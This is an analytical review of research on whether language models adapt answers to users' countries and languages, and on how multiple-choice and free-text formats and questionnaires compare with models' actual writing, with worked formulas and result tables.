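The seven models, all from 2024 and since replaced, were GPT-4o and six open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Most gaps were above 10 points. The largest was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps, with an average of 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B.

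The size of the gap also depends on the type of question. These are the percentages of questions for which Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer, where guessing would give 50%.

| Type of question | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| City where the user probably lives | 43% | 100% |
| User's probable first name | 61% | 91% |
| Customs, food and laws (written by a model) | 56% | 79% |
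| CulturalBench, an existing knowledge test | 75% | 86% |

In the city question, the model chooses whether the user is more likely to live in, say, Chicago or Istanbul. When the prompt includes "I live in Turkey", answering takes little cultural knowledge. On CulturalBench, the gap between naming the country and only implying it is just 11 points, so the headline figures probably overstate how much cultural knowledge goes unused.

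When the question was in English and named no country, Gemma 2 9B chose the American option only 60% of the time. Naming the United States raised this to 90%, about the same gain as naming France gave for French answers. These results also complicate the idea that models assume everyone is American, because this model seems to choose a country's answer consistently only when the question names that country.

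When the prompt didn't name a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. The study counts these as failures to give a valid answer, but a person might also reasonably decline to guess where a stranger lives.

Users don't have to name their country to get local answers. When the team put one local word before the question, such as "baguette", "lira" or "rickshaw", the gap shrank sharply for every model and language. (Some of the words were cities, and "Paris" comes close to naming France.)

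### Stories with the country named

Naming the country can make a model's open-ended writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 writing prompts, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. They measured how similar the responses to each prompt were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, and by a comparable amount for three other open models. For GPT-4o it rose from 0.317 to 0.324, a change within the margin of error.

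GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses and judged which was more stereotyped. For Gemma's Turkish responses, the stereotyping score rose from 0.003 to 0.222 when the prompt named Turkey. The score for faithfulness to the culture, also judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0.083 to 0.267. Both scores rose in all five languages. The only judge was another language model, so people from these countries might disagree with its judgments.

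One possible reason for the stereotypes is that "I live in Turkey" is an odd thing to say before asking for a story about a kite. A model may treat it as a request for local details. If so, a test that names the country measures how a model responds to an unusual remark, and its results may not carry over to a Turkish parent who just asks for a bedtime story.

The researchers tried to get local answers without the sentence about the country. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's internal activity with and without it, took the average difference, and added that to the model's activity while it answered other prompts. In one version, this raised the share of local answers to the city questions from 43% to 80%. In four of the five languages, the resulting texts were less stereotyped than those from prompts that named the country. As in the Portuguese experiment, the model had knowledge that the question's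 language alone didn't bring out. Ordinary users can't make this change, though a developer could.

### Weak language skills and missing knowledge

The gap has a drawback as a measure, because it changes the language and the mention of the country together. In the invented case, suppose the Turkish question with the country named gives 0.70. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$0.80 - 0.55 = (0.80 - 0.70) + (0.70 - 0.55) = 0.10 + 0.15$$

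Switching from English to Turkish lowers the score by 0.10, and leaving out the country lowers it by 0.15. If the middle score were 0.60, the language would account for most of the gap, and the developer should work on the model's Turkish.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, looked more closely at the effect of language. They tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages. A model may do badly on questions about Nepal in Nepali because it reads Nepali poorly, even if Nepali gives it better access to what it knows about the country. To separate these effects, the team asked general and cultural questions in both English and the local language. General questions show the cost of the language itself, and subtracting that cost from the result on cultural questions leaves the effect on cultural knowledge:

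$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\theta_{\text{cultural, local}} - \theta_{\text{cultural, English}}) - (\theta_{\text{general, local}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}})$$

This is called a difference-in-differences. Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, estimated separately for each kind of question and each language. Cultural questions may simply be harder than general ones, so the researchers also estimated a difficulty $b$ for every question, which stays the same in translation. The chance of a correct answer is

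$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

On general questions, models' ability was on average 0.79 lower in the local language than in English. A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time in English would do so about 51% of the time in the local language. The table shows averages for groups of languages, ordered from those with the least digital text and other resources to those with the most. Negative numbers mean that ability was higher in English.

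| Languages | General questions | Cultural questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | -1.22 | -0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | -0.95 | -0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | -0.76 | -0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | -0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages usually give better access to local knowledge, but that weak language skills hide the advantage.

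Translation could produce some of this pattern. The general questions come from an English exam collection and were translated into the other languages, while the cultural questions come from local sources and were translated into English by a model. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers scores in the local language on general questions and in English on cultural ones. Both effects would increase the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the translated cultural questions and removed poor ones, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

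The results of this study show that a cultural test translated into English would tend to overestimate how well a model serves Telugu speakers and underestimate how well it serves French speakers. The prompts named the country in both languages, so the results don't show whether a model can work out the country from the language.

### Questions that leave out the place

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026) tested what models do when language is the only cue to the user's location. Its benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on a place that the question doesn't mention, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for 49 combinations of language and place, such as Spanish in Honduras and German in Austria, which gave 2,156 items. The 32 models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5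 and Gemini 3 Pro, received only the question, without instructions or answer options.

To detect an American default, the team counted how often responses in the 11 other languages contained the American answer. Some of these answers are also correct locally. In the dataset, for example, the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. They therefore subtracted the share that one would expect from such overlaps:

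$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{expected}} = 0.50 - 0.26 = 0.24$$

This is an average over all models. The scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Models replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5% of responses, much less often than a score of 0.24 might suggest. For example, a model answered a question in French about the signing of the constitution with the date of the American constitution. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In 8.7%, several answers were valid for the language, and the model preferred the one that matched the United States.

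The measure also penalises thorough answers. LocQA includes the United States among its 20 Spanish-speaking places, so a response in Spanish that listed the right answer for all 20 would always include the American one and look strongly biased. This matters for the study's finding that training a model as an assistant increases the American default, because assistants list more answers than base models do, and the increase in the number of answers correlates at 0.95 with the increase in the default. Still, the added answers could be for any country, and assistants often choose the United States.

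Models also favoured some countries over others that share a language. Spanish responses matched Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than the dataset would predict, and Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. Places with more speakers generally did better (r = 0.64). Mor-Lan and colleagues treat this as a bias, but it is also a sensible guess, because a question in Spanish is more likely to come from Mexico than from Honduras. However, it consistently fails users from the less favoured countries.

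When the prompt did name the place, American answers made up a larger share of errors in more accurate models. That share can rise even as the number of such errors falls. If one model makes 30 errors, six of them American, and a better model makes ten, four of them American, the share rises from 20% to 40% while the number falls from six to four.

LocQA is closer to ordinary use than a test with instructions and answer options. However, it covers facts rather than norms or values, and it includes some questions that few people would ask, such as how many inflected forms most verbs have.

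### Shops, phone numbers and units of measurement

People also reveal where they live through details in a conversation. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, studied such details with CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 English conversations with users from ten countries. Each conversation concerns an image and ends with a question such as "What is the temperature?" The model has to reply with a number and a unit, so a French user should get Celsius and an American user Fahrenheit. The researchers varied how much the conversation revealed:

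| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No conversation | Only the image and the final question |
| Neutral | A conversation with phrases such as "an online platform" in place of cues |
| One cue | A conversation cut off after one cue, such as a purchase from Fnac.com |
| Two cues | A conversation cut off after a second cue, such as a French phone number |
| Full conversation | The whole conversation with both cues |
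| Country stated | The neutral conversation with a phrase such as "I am from France" |

The models tested were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 families. When asked directly where the user was from, the best model in each family was right about 80% of the time after one cue and nearly always after two. Their accuracy in choosing units started between 30% and 60% without cues and rose much more slowly as cues were added. Stating the country narrowed the difference for every family except Llama.

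The accuracy figures for units are hard to interpret because most of the ten countries use the metric system. Based on the dataset's published counts, a model that always used metric units and gave prices in dollars would be right in 74% of the conversations without using any cues. The models' starting scores show that they didn't follow this rule consistently. But given only the final question, they mostly used metric units and dollars, a combination that none of the ten countries uses, even though the country they guessed most often was the United States.

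The models chose the right unit much more often when they could reason before answering, and more often still when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the strongest models chose the right unit about as often as they identified the country. They evidently knew where the user came from and which units people use there, but often didn't combine the two. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still chose the right unit clearly less often than they identified the country.

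Even CAPRI's implicit condition gives the model more help than ordinary users do. The prompt tells the model to play the chatbot and answer in line with the user's cultural background, so the model only has to infer what that background is. Someone who asks about a thermometer doesn't add such an instruction. If models often ignore a cue when told to consider the user's background, they probably ignore it at least as often without that instruction.

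People make mistakes on this task too. Annotators who had lived in the relevant country chose the right units in 91% of conversations, but in only 75% of the American conversations mixed in as a check, apparently because some kept using their own country's units.

The dataset also includes questions without a fixed answer, such as whether to call a time "afternoon" or "evening". Adding "I am from Iran" or a similar phrase to a neutral conversation changed the answer in 3% to 9% of cases, depending on the model. Nobody has established how often the answer should change, so this might be too little adaptation or about the right amount.

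### Health advice after earlier conversations

Customs vary more within a country than currencies do, so *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) gives users from the same culture different attitudes to its norms. It has 60 personas, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. For each cultural value, the researchers decided at random whether the persona shared it (+1) or not (-1). A persona's score for a norm is the average over the values behind that norm. For example, they link hesitating to ask questions to two Afghan values, respect for authority and politeness. A persona with both values follows the norm, a persona with neither avoids it, and a persona with only one is neutral.

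GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations for each persona. The team removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept greetings such as "Namaste" and remarks such as "I eat halal food". Each model received these conversations followed by one of 52 questions from online health forums. The models received no instruction to consider the user's culture, so this set-up is more like ordinary use than CAPRI is.

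GPT-5.2 scored the answers against a checklist for each persona. The follow rate is the share of followed norms that the answer accommodated, and the avoid rate is the same for norms that the persona rejects. The table shows both for the question alone, with the earlier conversations, and with the persona's norms written into the system prompt. It omits Qwen 3.5, which often produced no answer when given extra context. (The paper's text lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models, but its results have DeepSeek-R1 instead.)

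| Model | Follow: alone | Follow: conversations | Follow: norms stated | Avoid: alone | Avoid: conversations | Avoid: norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 47.3% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1% | 4.9% | 26.7% | 38.2% | 45.3% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 23.7% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 90B | 1.8% | 2.6% | 14.5% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 25.5% |

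The avoid rate, which the researchers describe as resistance to stereotypes, was 47% for GPT-5.2 even when it had no information about the user. Generic advice rarely mentions consulting family elders, so it suits a persona who doesn't want to consult them. The 18 conversations raised GPT-5.2's avoid rate by only about four points, and that gain is the better measure of adaptation. Telling the models to look for cultural cues step by step raised the follow rates by less than six points.

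The follow rates are low even when the system prompt states the norms, so inferring them can't be the only problem. The checklist may also be too demanding. An answer about a skin rash may have no natural way to reflect every norm a persona follows, although the team selected questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to over 90% of the norms. The exact percentages are also not very reliable, because in a sample of 50 responses GPT-5.2's scores agreed with the two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. The rise from under 7% to over 20% for three of the models is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a benchmark that states users' norms would overestimate how well the same models serve people who only imply them.

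### Adapt, ask or stay neutral

It isn't obvious that a model should act on every cue, though these studies mostly treat failure to adapt as a fault. Miao and colleagues call their own choice of measurement units relatively safe, but they list risks of personalisation in general: echo chambers, stereotypes, misread intentions and neglect of people with more than one culture. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research in which models assumed from names that users belonged to the majority culture, and other research in which models relied on stereotypes even after users had stated who they were.

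Miao and colleagues write the ideal answer as an average over the backgrounds a user might have:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_B P(y \mid X, B)\, P(B \mid X)$$

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a user lives in Egypt. Nearly everyone there pays in Egyptian pounds, so pounds are about 90% likely to be the right currency. Suppose also that 70% of people in Egypt, and 20% of people elsewhere, would want a blessing in a wedding speech. The chance that this user wants one is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, so a model that included one would be wrong about one time in three. Identifying the country more reliably would hardly help, because even certainty would raise the chance only to 0.70.

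The case for adapting to the user's country is therefore strong for units, currencies and laws, where one good cue is usually enough. It is much weaker for religion, family roles or attitudes to doctors, because what users say about their own lives is better evidence than their nationality. If a patient says that her father makes the family's medical decisions, the model can use that information whatever country she comes from.

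Often a model can't give a neutral answer, because a temperature needs a unit and a drinking age depends on a country's law. A model that doesn't use cues about the user's country has to fall back on a default, and the user may not notice that it is foreign. French users would notice a price in dollars, but they might miss that advice about jaywalking fines came from American law. A model can sometimes give both versions, such as 40 °C (104 °F), or say that the emergency number is 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain. But an answer that covers all 20 Spanish-speaking countries this way soon becomes unreadable.

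Asking which country the user is in is better when getting the answer right matters and the cues are weak, for example when someone wants to know how much parental leave the law allows. Asking takes the user only a little time, but it would be tiresome before every recipe, and a person who needs an ambulance shouldn't have to answer a question first.

Current benchmarks give developers little reason to teach models when to ask which country a user is in. In Veselovsky's study, declining to guess counts as failing to give a valid answer. CAPRI's instructions require a value and a unit even when the model is unsure. In LocQA, 18% of responses contained none of the listed answers, and models with more of these responses automatically got a lower score for American bias. A model that asked for the user's country would therefore be counted as giving no valid answer in Veselovsky's study but appear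 less biased in LocQA.

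## Picking an answer compared with writing one

Several teams have given models the same questions with and without a list of answers, and the results often differ. The format causes some of the difference, but the written version is often also harder or marked more strictly.

### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and can't stay neutral. Their answers place them on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave the quiz to language models. Ten of them used prompts that forced the model to choose.

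The team ran its own experiments in January 2024 on ten models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now of historical interest. When the prompt listed the four options without insisting on a choice, three of the four GPT versions never chose one. Even the most compliant model, Mistral 7B v0.1, failed to choose for about a quarter of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the answers that didn't count as a choice. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. It refused to answer in only six. Forcing a model to choose hides this behaviour, which people would see if they asked a chatbot about taxes.

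GPT-3.5 and Mistral then wrote about each proposition, for example in a blog post, still under instructions to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose an option but mostly disagreed when it wrote. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

This one-sided pattern looks more like a response habit than a different set of political views, because a model that tends to agree when it picks options, or to object when it writes, would produce it on any topic. Röttger and colleagues report that most of the changes moved the models towards right-wing and libertarian positions, but this may just reflect how many of the propositions have left-wing or authoritarian wording. The prompts also differed in more than format, since the multiple-choice version added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

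Even so, a closed quiz cannot predict what a model will write if the result depends on a habit that appears only when the model picks from options. Researchers still use the quiz, though more cautiously. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a practical basis for large comparisons but limits its conclusions to positions on the quiz itself.

### Recognising and explaining Igbo customs

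*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 296 questions about the culture of Igbo speakers, who number about 30 million in southern Nigeria. Native speakers checked each question. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The model picks from four options in the multiple-choice version and explains the answer in two to four sentences in the open-ended version.

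A native-speaking linguist marked the written answers to 59 of the questions, which each model answered in three combinations of English and Igbo, giving 177 answers per model. On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its written answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, choosing the right option 97.2% of the time and getting 26.0% of its written answers fully correct. None of the other six models got more than 4.5% of its written answers fully correct. Most models' written answers were about as inaccurate in English, so Igbo wasn't the main problem. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

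With four options, a model that knows nothing will be right 25% of the time. If GPT-4o mini knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, then

$$0.870 = k + 0.25(1 - k), \qquad k = 0.827$$

Blind guessing therefore accounts for only about four points of the gap. Informed guessing could account for many more. One wrong option about sharing within a family is that everyone must get equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject that with little knowledge of Igbo life. When everything was in English, seven of the eight models scored above 96%, including two with only 8 billion parameters, so the options probably make the right answer easy to guess.

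The marking matters much more than blind guessing. The linguist gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria, and "fully correct" means 2 points for *epistemic fidelity* (accuracy about Igbo culture). GPT-4o mini averaged 0.062 on this criterion, or 11 points over 177 answers. Eight of those points came from its four fully correct answers and the other three from answers that got 1 point each, so counting partly correct answers would hardly help. But when Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the same answers, GPT-4o mini's average rose to 0.672.

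| Measure for GPT-4o mini | Result |
|---|---|
| Right option chosen | 87.0% |
| Right option chosen, corrected for blind guessing | 82.7% |
| Share of accuracy points, with Gemini as the marker | 33.6% |
| Share of accuracy points, with the linguist as the marker | 3.1% |
| Fully correct answers, with the linguist as the marker | 2.3% |

Changing who marks the answers closes about 30 points of the gap. Uzor and colleagues treat the linguist's marks as the standard, which is reasonable when a model may not know the culture it is judging. But only one linguist marked the answers, and gave every answer the same score for accuracy as for richness of detail. The researchers argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, which doesn't explain why no answer was accurate but lacking in detail. If brief, correct answers lost points for accuracy too, the 2.3% partly measures depth.

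Even with the lenient marker and the correction for guessing, a gap of about 49 points remains. Some of it must exist because explaining a custom takes more knowledge than recognising its meaning. Testing a group of Igbo speakers on both versions would show how much more. The multiple-choice score is a bad predictor of how often GPT-4o mini will explain an Igbo custom correctly, but the 85-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the format alone.

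### Naming a god from memory

One-word answers are easier to mark. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) asked 18 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models, to name figures from ten mythologies by role. The 27 roles included the supreme sky god, and software compared each answer with the expected name. On average, the models gave the right name 26% of the time. When they chose from ten names, they were right 67% of the time, or about 63% after correcting for blind guessing.

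The ten names belonged to the figures who fill the same role in the ten mythologies. The team chose them to match another test with ten possible answers, which used a simple classifier to identify the mythology from a model's internal activity. Selection results are therefore comparable with that test, but not with naming a god from memory. Selecting the Norse sky god only requires identifying which of the ten names is Norse, while writing the name requires knowing which Norse god has that role. A list of ten Norse names would have made the comparison between selecting and writing fairer.

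A smaller problem is that the answer key gives Thor as the Norse sky god, although Chelombitko and colleagues note that the chief god of the sky is Odin. A model that writes "Odin" is therefore marked wrong, while a model picking from the listed options never has to choose between the two. Few errors seem to be of this kind, however. A model that thought the answer was Odin would presumably have repeated the name, but when a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its answers started with the same word only 1.1% of the time.

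### Values, where no answer is correct

Questions about values have no answer key, so researchers compare a model's answers with people's or with its own answers in another format. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared models' answers with those of people in Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Every prompt named a country and described a persona, a married 52-year-old man with higher education, so even the free-text versions are explicit prompts.

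The researchers conclude that models match human answers better when the format constrains them less. Their score is 100% for a perfect match and falls as an answer moves away from the human one on the scale. These are averages over the five models, calculated from the English-language results. (The Bengali results look unreliable, because three of their four columns repeat the English figures, shifted by one column.)

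| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey options | 69.2% | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Survey options, reversed | 70.9% | 72.9% | 55.1% |
| Free text, clear stance demanded | 60.4% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Free text, no stance demanded | 72.4% | 71.6% | 66.8% |

Free-text answers improve the match for the United States by 8 to 10 points. For the other two countries, they help in one version and hurt in the other. The average gain across all three countries is only two or three points, measured on ten questions.

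The free-text version also changes the question. The survey asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, while the free-text prompt asks for an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable." Someone who would rate abortion at 7 could still reject that statement. So the results don't show that removing the options makes a model more faithful to a culture.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), Llama 3, GPT-4o and several other models answered questions such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, both by choosing an option and by writing an argument. Llama 3 then judged whether each argument supported or opposed the topic. The larger models were relatively consistent between the two formats, though free-text answers to related questions were somewhat less consistent with each other than multiple-choice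 answers.

This conflicts with the Political Compass results less than it seems to, because even there about two-thirds of the propositions didn't go from agreement to disagreement. The remaining difference may come from the models, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B were weaker than most of those Moore and colleagues tested, and from the wording, since a plain question may be less likely than a one-sided statement to trigger a habit of agreeing.

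*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison, covering 5,144 situations and 35 versions of open models. The near-zero correlation mentioned earlier was between models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and their free-text responses to situations outside it. The researchers also had models respond to the same situations by rating prepared responses one at a time, choosing between two of them, and writing their own. They then ranked the ten Schwartz values for each model and format.

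| What the comparison covers | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices, same situations | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text, same situations | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text, same situations | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free text, different content | 0.04 |

Agreement is lower when models respond to the same situations in free text, which is evidence that the answer format matters. But the drop from 0.43 to 0.04 suggests that a questionnaire's content matters at least as much as its answer options. The sets of models differ slightly between rows, and Chetvergov and colleagues treat the free-text correlations as exploratory because their software found too few usable value labels in some of the data.

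They also tested whether prepared responses are good substitutes for what a model would write. Each model chose between its own earlier answer and a prepared one, with the pair shown in both orders. A score of 1 means it always chose its own, and -1 means it always chose the prepared one. All 17 model versions with enough usable data chose their own more often, with a median score of 0.79. The models may have favoured the style of their own answers more than the content. Either way, a test that offers only prepared answers often leaves out the one the model would have chosen.

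### Coding what a model wrote

When a model writes its own answer, it can refuse, hedge, give both sides or choose what to talk about. In one situation from *STONIC*, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a prepared response about support and financial advice. Its own answer instead covered legal options, safety and regaining control, which no choice among the prepared responses could have shown.

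To compare such answers, a person or a model has to code them, which means sorting them into categories or giving them a score. Coding can discard the detail that free text adds. Röttger and colleagues put refusals and balanced answers into a single category, "neither". Kabir and colleagues found that about 5% to 7% of free-text answers for Germany and the United States didn't fit the survey scale, mostly on God and abortion, compared with none for Bangladesh. One answer said that a relationship with God is a private matter, which is a recognisable view but can't be placed on a scale from 1 to 10.

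Coders also make mistakes, and these depend heavily on what they have to judge.

| What the coder judges | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a Political Compass proposition | Model against people | 99–100% correct |
| Position on a survey scale | Model against people | 95.7% correct |
| Support for or opposition to a topic | Models against each other | kappa 0.7 |
| Presence of Schwartz values | People against each other | kappa 0.415 |
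| Accuracy about Igbo culture | Model against a linguist | kappa 0.11 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The near-perfect result for the Political Compass is partly due to the prompts, which told the models to take a clear stance. Only 5% of the answers in that check were neither for nor against. Ordinary answers are hedged more, which makes them harder to code. Kabir's team noticed this with the 1-to-10 scales, on which people struggled to score ambiguous answers but models did so readily.

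A coder who is usually right can still distort the result. Let $p$ be the true share of texts with some feature, $m$ the share of those that the coder misses, and $f$ the share of the other texts in which the coder wrongly sees the feature. The coded share is

$$p_{\text{coded}} = p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f$$

Suppose 10 of 100 wedding speeches contain a blessing. A coder who misses 10% of the blessings and wrongly sees one in 10% of the other speeches will find nine real blessings and nine false ones. The coder is right about 90% of the speeches but reports blessings in 18% of them instead of 10%.

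The models keep their order if the coder makes the same errors for all of them, but the order may change if the coder mistakes one model's polite style for religious language. Coding programs can also disagree widely. In *STONIC*, one program found a value in only 53% of the free-text answers, while another found several values in 96% of the same answers. Collecting more answers wouldn't show which program was right.

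### Which differences come from the format

The Political Compass study and *STONIC* come closest to isolating the effect of answer format, because they keep the topics the same and ask about stances or values instead of knowledge. But the Political Compass prompts applied unequal pressure, and the value labels in *STONIC* depend on the software. The Igbo gap mixes the effect of format with those of a harder task and a strict marker. The mythology study has simpler marking, but picking an answer requires less knowledge than naming one. Kabir's small gains could come from the changed questions.

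For tests of knowledge, the format seems to affect the level of the scores much more than the order of the models. The rank correlation between selecting and naming gods, calculated from the published averages, is 0.87 across the 18 models. For the eight models in the Igbo study, the correlation between multiple-choice accuracy on all 296 questions and the linguist's accuracy marks on the 59 is 0.86. Both groups mix small and large models, which makes the order more likely to hold across formats. A developer could still use the closed scores to find the stronger models, but a score of 87% doesn't mean that a model can explain 87% of the Igbo questions.

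The effects of training can also carry over between formats. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) studied models that change their answers with the language of the question, for example by naming Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish to the same British user. They trained three open models to prefer whichever multiple-choice answer was most common across eight languages. Although the training used only multiple-choice questions, the models also became more consistent in free text. A consistent model can still be wrong, for example if it names Cervantes to the British user in every language. In Song's study, by contrast, the effects of assistant training on questionnaire answers didn't carry over to everyday responses.

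## Whether stated values predict behaviour across models

Anyone who compares models with a questionnaire assumes that the model with the higher score will also show more of the trait in use. A hospital that wants a cautious assistant, for example, might pick the model that describes itself as the most cautious. The response probabilities that Song and colleagues used can't test this assumption because they aren't comparable between models. Three other studies can test it, because each scored what at least 16 models wrote and compared those scores with the models' questionnaire answers.

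### Sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* paired three established questionnaires with tasks that users might realistically give a model. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all were from 2025 or earlier. Seventeen models answered the questionnaires, and 16 of them could follow the task instructions.

| Trait | What the questionnaire covers | Task | Measure of behaviour |
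|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Statements such as "Women are too easily offended" | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far the wording follows gender stereotypes |
| Racism | Beliefs about why Black Americans are worse off | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users | How much better off the neighbourhoods are that white users get |
| Morality | Five moral foundations, such as authority and purity | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | How often the advice favours the foundation |

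For sexism and racism, the rank correlations between questionnaire and behaviour were negative, ranging from weak to strong. So the less racist a model looked on the questionnaire, the more it tended to send Black users to poorer neighbourhoods than white users. For the moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

Model size may explain much of the result for racism. The gap between the neighbourhoods was 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.83 for the 14B model, 2.66 for the 32B and 3.21 for the 72B. For Gemma 3 1B it was 0.01. The researchers note that larger models within a family tended to show more bias in the housing task but score lower on the racism test. A larger model has probably learned more about which parts of Chicago are prosperous and which questionnaire answers are acceptable. A very small model that can't distinguish the neighbourhoods will show almost no gap,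 whatever its attitudes. The correlation might therefore be different among models of similar size.

The sexism measure has a flaw of its own. The researchers counted words from five lists, including a "communal" list with words such as "warm" and "caring". If these words make up a share $p_f$ of the letters for women and $p_m$ of the letters for men, the odds ratio is

$$OR = \frac{p_f/(1-p_f)}{p_m/(1-p_m)}$$

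A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a model's sexism score is the average ratio over the five lists. The communal list contains "her" and "him" but not "his". In a letter for a woman, "I admire her" and "her work" both count, while in a letter for a man, "I admire him" counts but "his work" doesn't. If the other communal words make up 3% of every letter, "her" adds 5 percentage points in the letters for women, and "him" adds 1 in the letters for men, the ratio is (0.08/0.92)/(0.04/0.96), or 2.09. The model then gets a sexism score of 1.22 even if the other four lists show no difference. The real scores ran from 1.42 to 1.75, so pronouns could account for a good part of them. The ranking may also partly reflect how often each model writes a pronoun instead of a name.

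On purity, 11 of the 16 models scored between 0.49 and 0.52, and a single model's score typically varied by 0.02 to 0.05 between runs. The order of those 11 models is therefore mostly noise, so no questionnaire could have predicted it well.

These problems make the negative correlations hard to interpret, and I would be wary of treating good test scores as a sign of hidden prejudice. Still, nobody could have used these questionnaires to choose the model that wrote the fairest letters or gave the fairest housing advice.

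### Advice on difficult decisions

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) match the questionnaire and the task more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They collected statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them to describe the advice a model gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should do this. For each of 155 statements, a model wrote 16 dilemmas, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 remained. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked her savings or her work schedule.

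The 25 models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rated their agreement with the statements and answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words. Another model then identified the recommended action. The comparison with self-ratings used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed, because on the others a model might simply have followed an obvious norm.

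Every model rated itself below 4 for impulsiveness on a 1-to-7 scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait.

The first finding, which concerns the level of the trait, is weaker than it appears. A rating of 4 has no natural equivalent in percentages of advice, and people themselves were divided on these dilemmas. A model can, without contradiction, hold that people should think before they act and still tell someone to confront a lying colleague today. The second finding, which directly concerns how the models rank, is more surprising because the statements described advice and the dilemmas came from those same statements.

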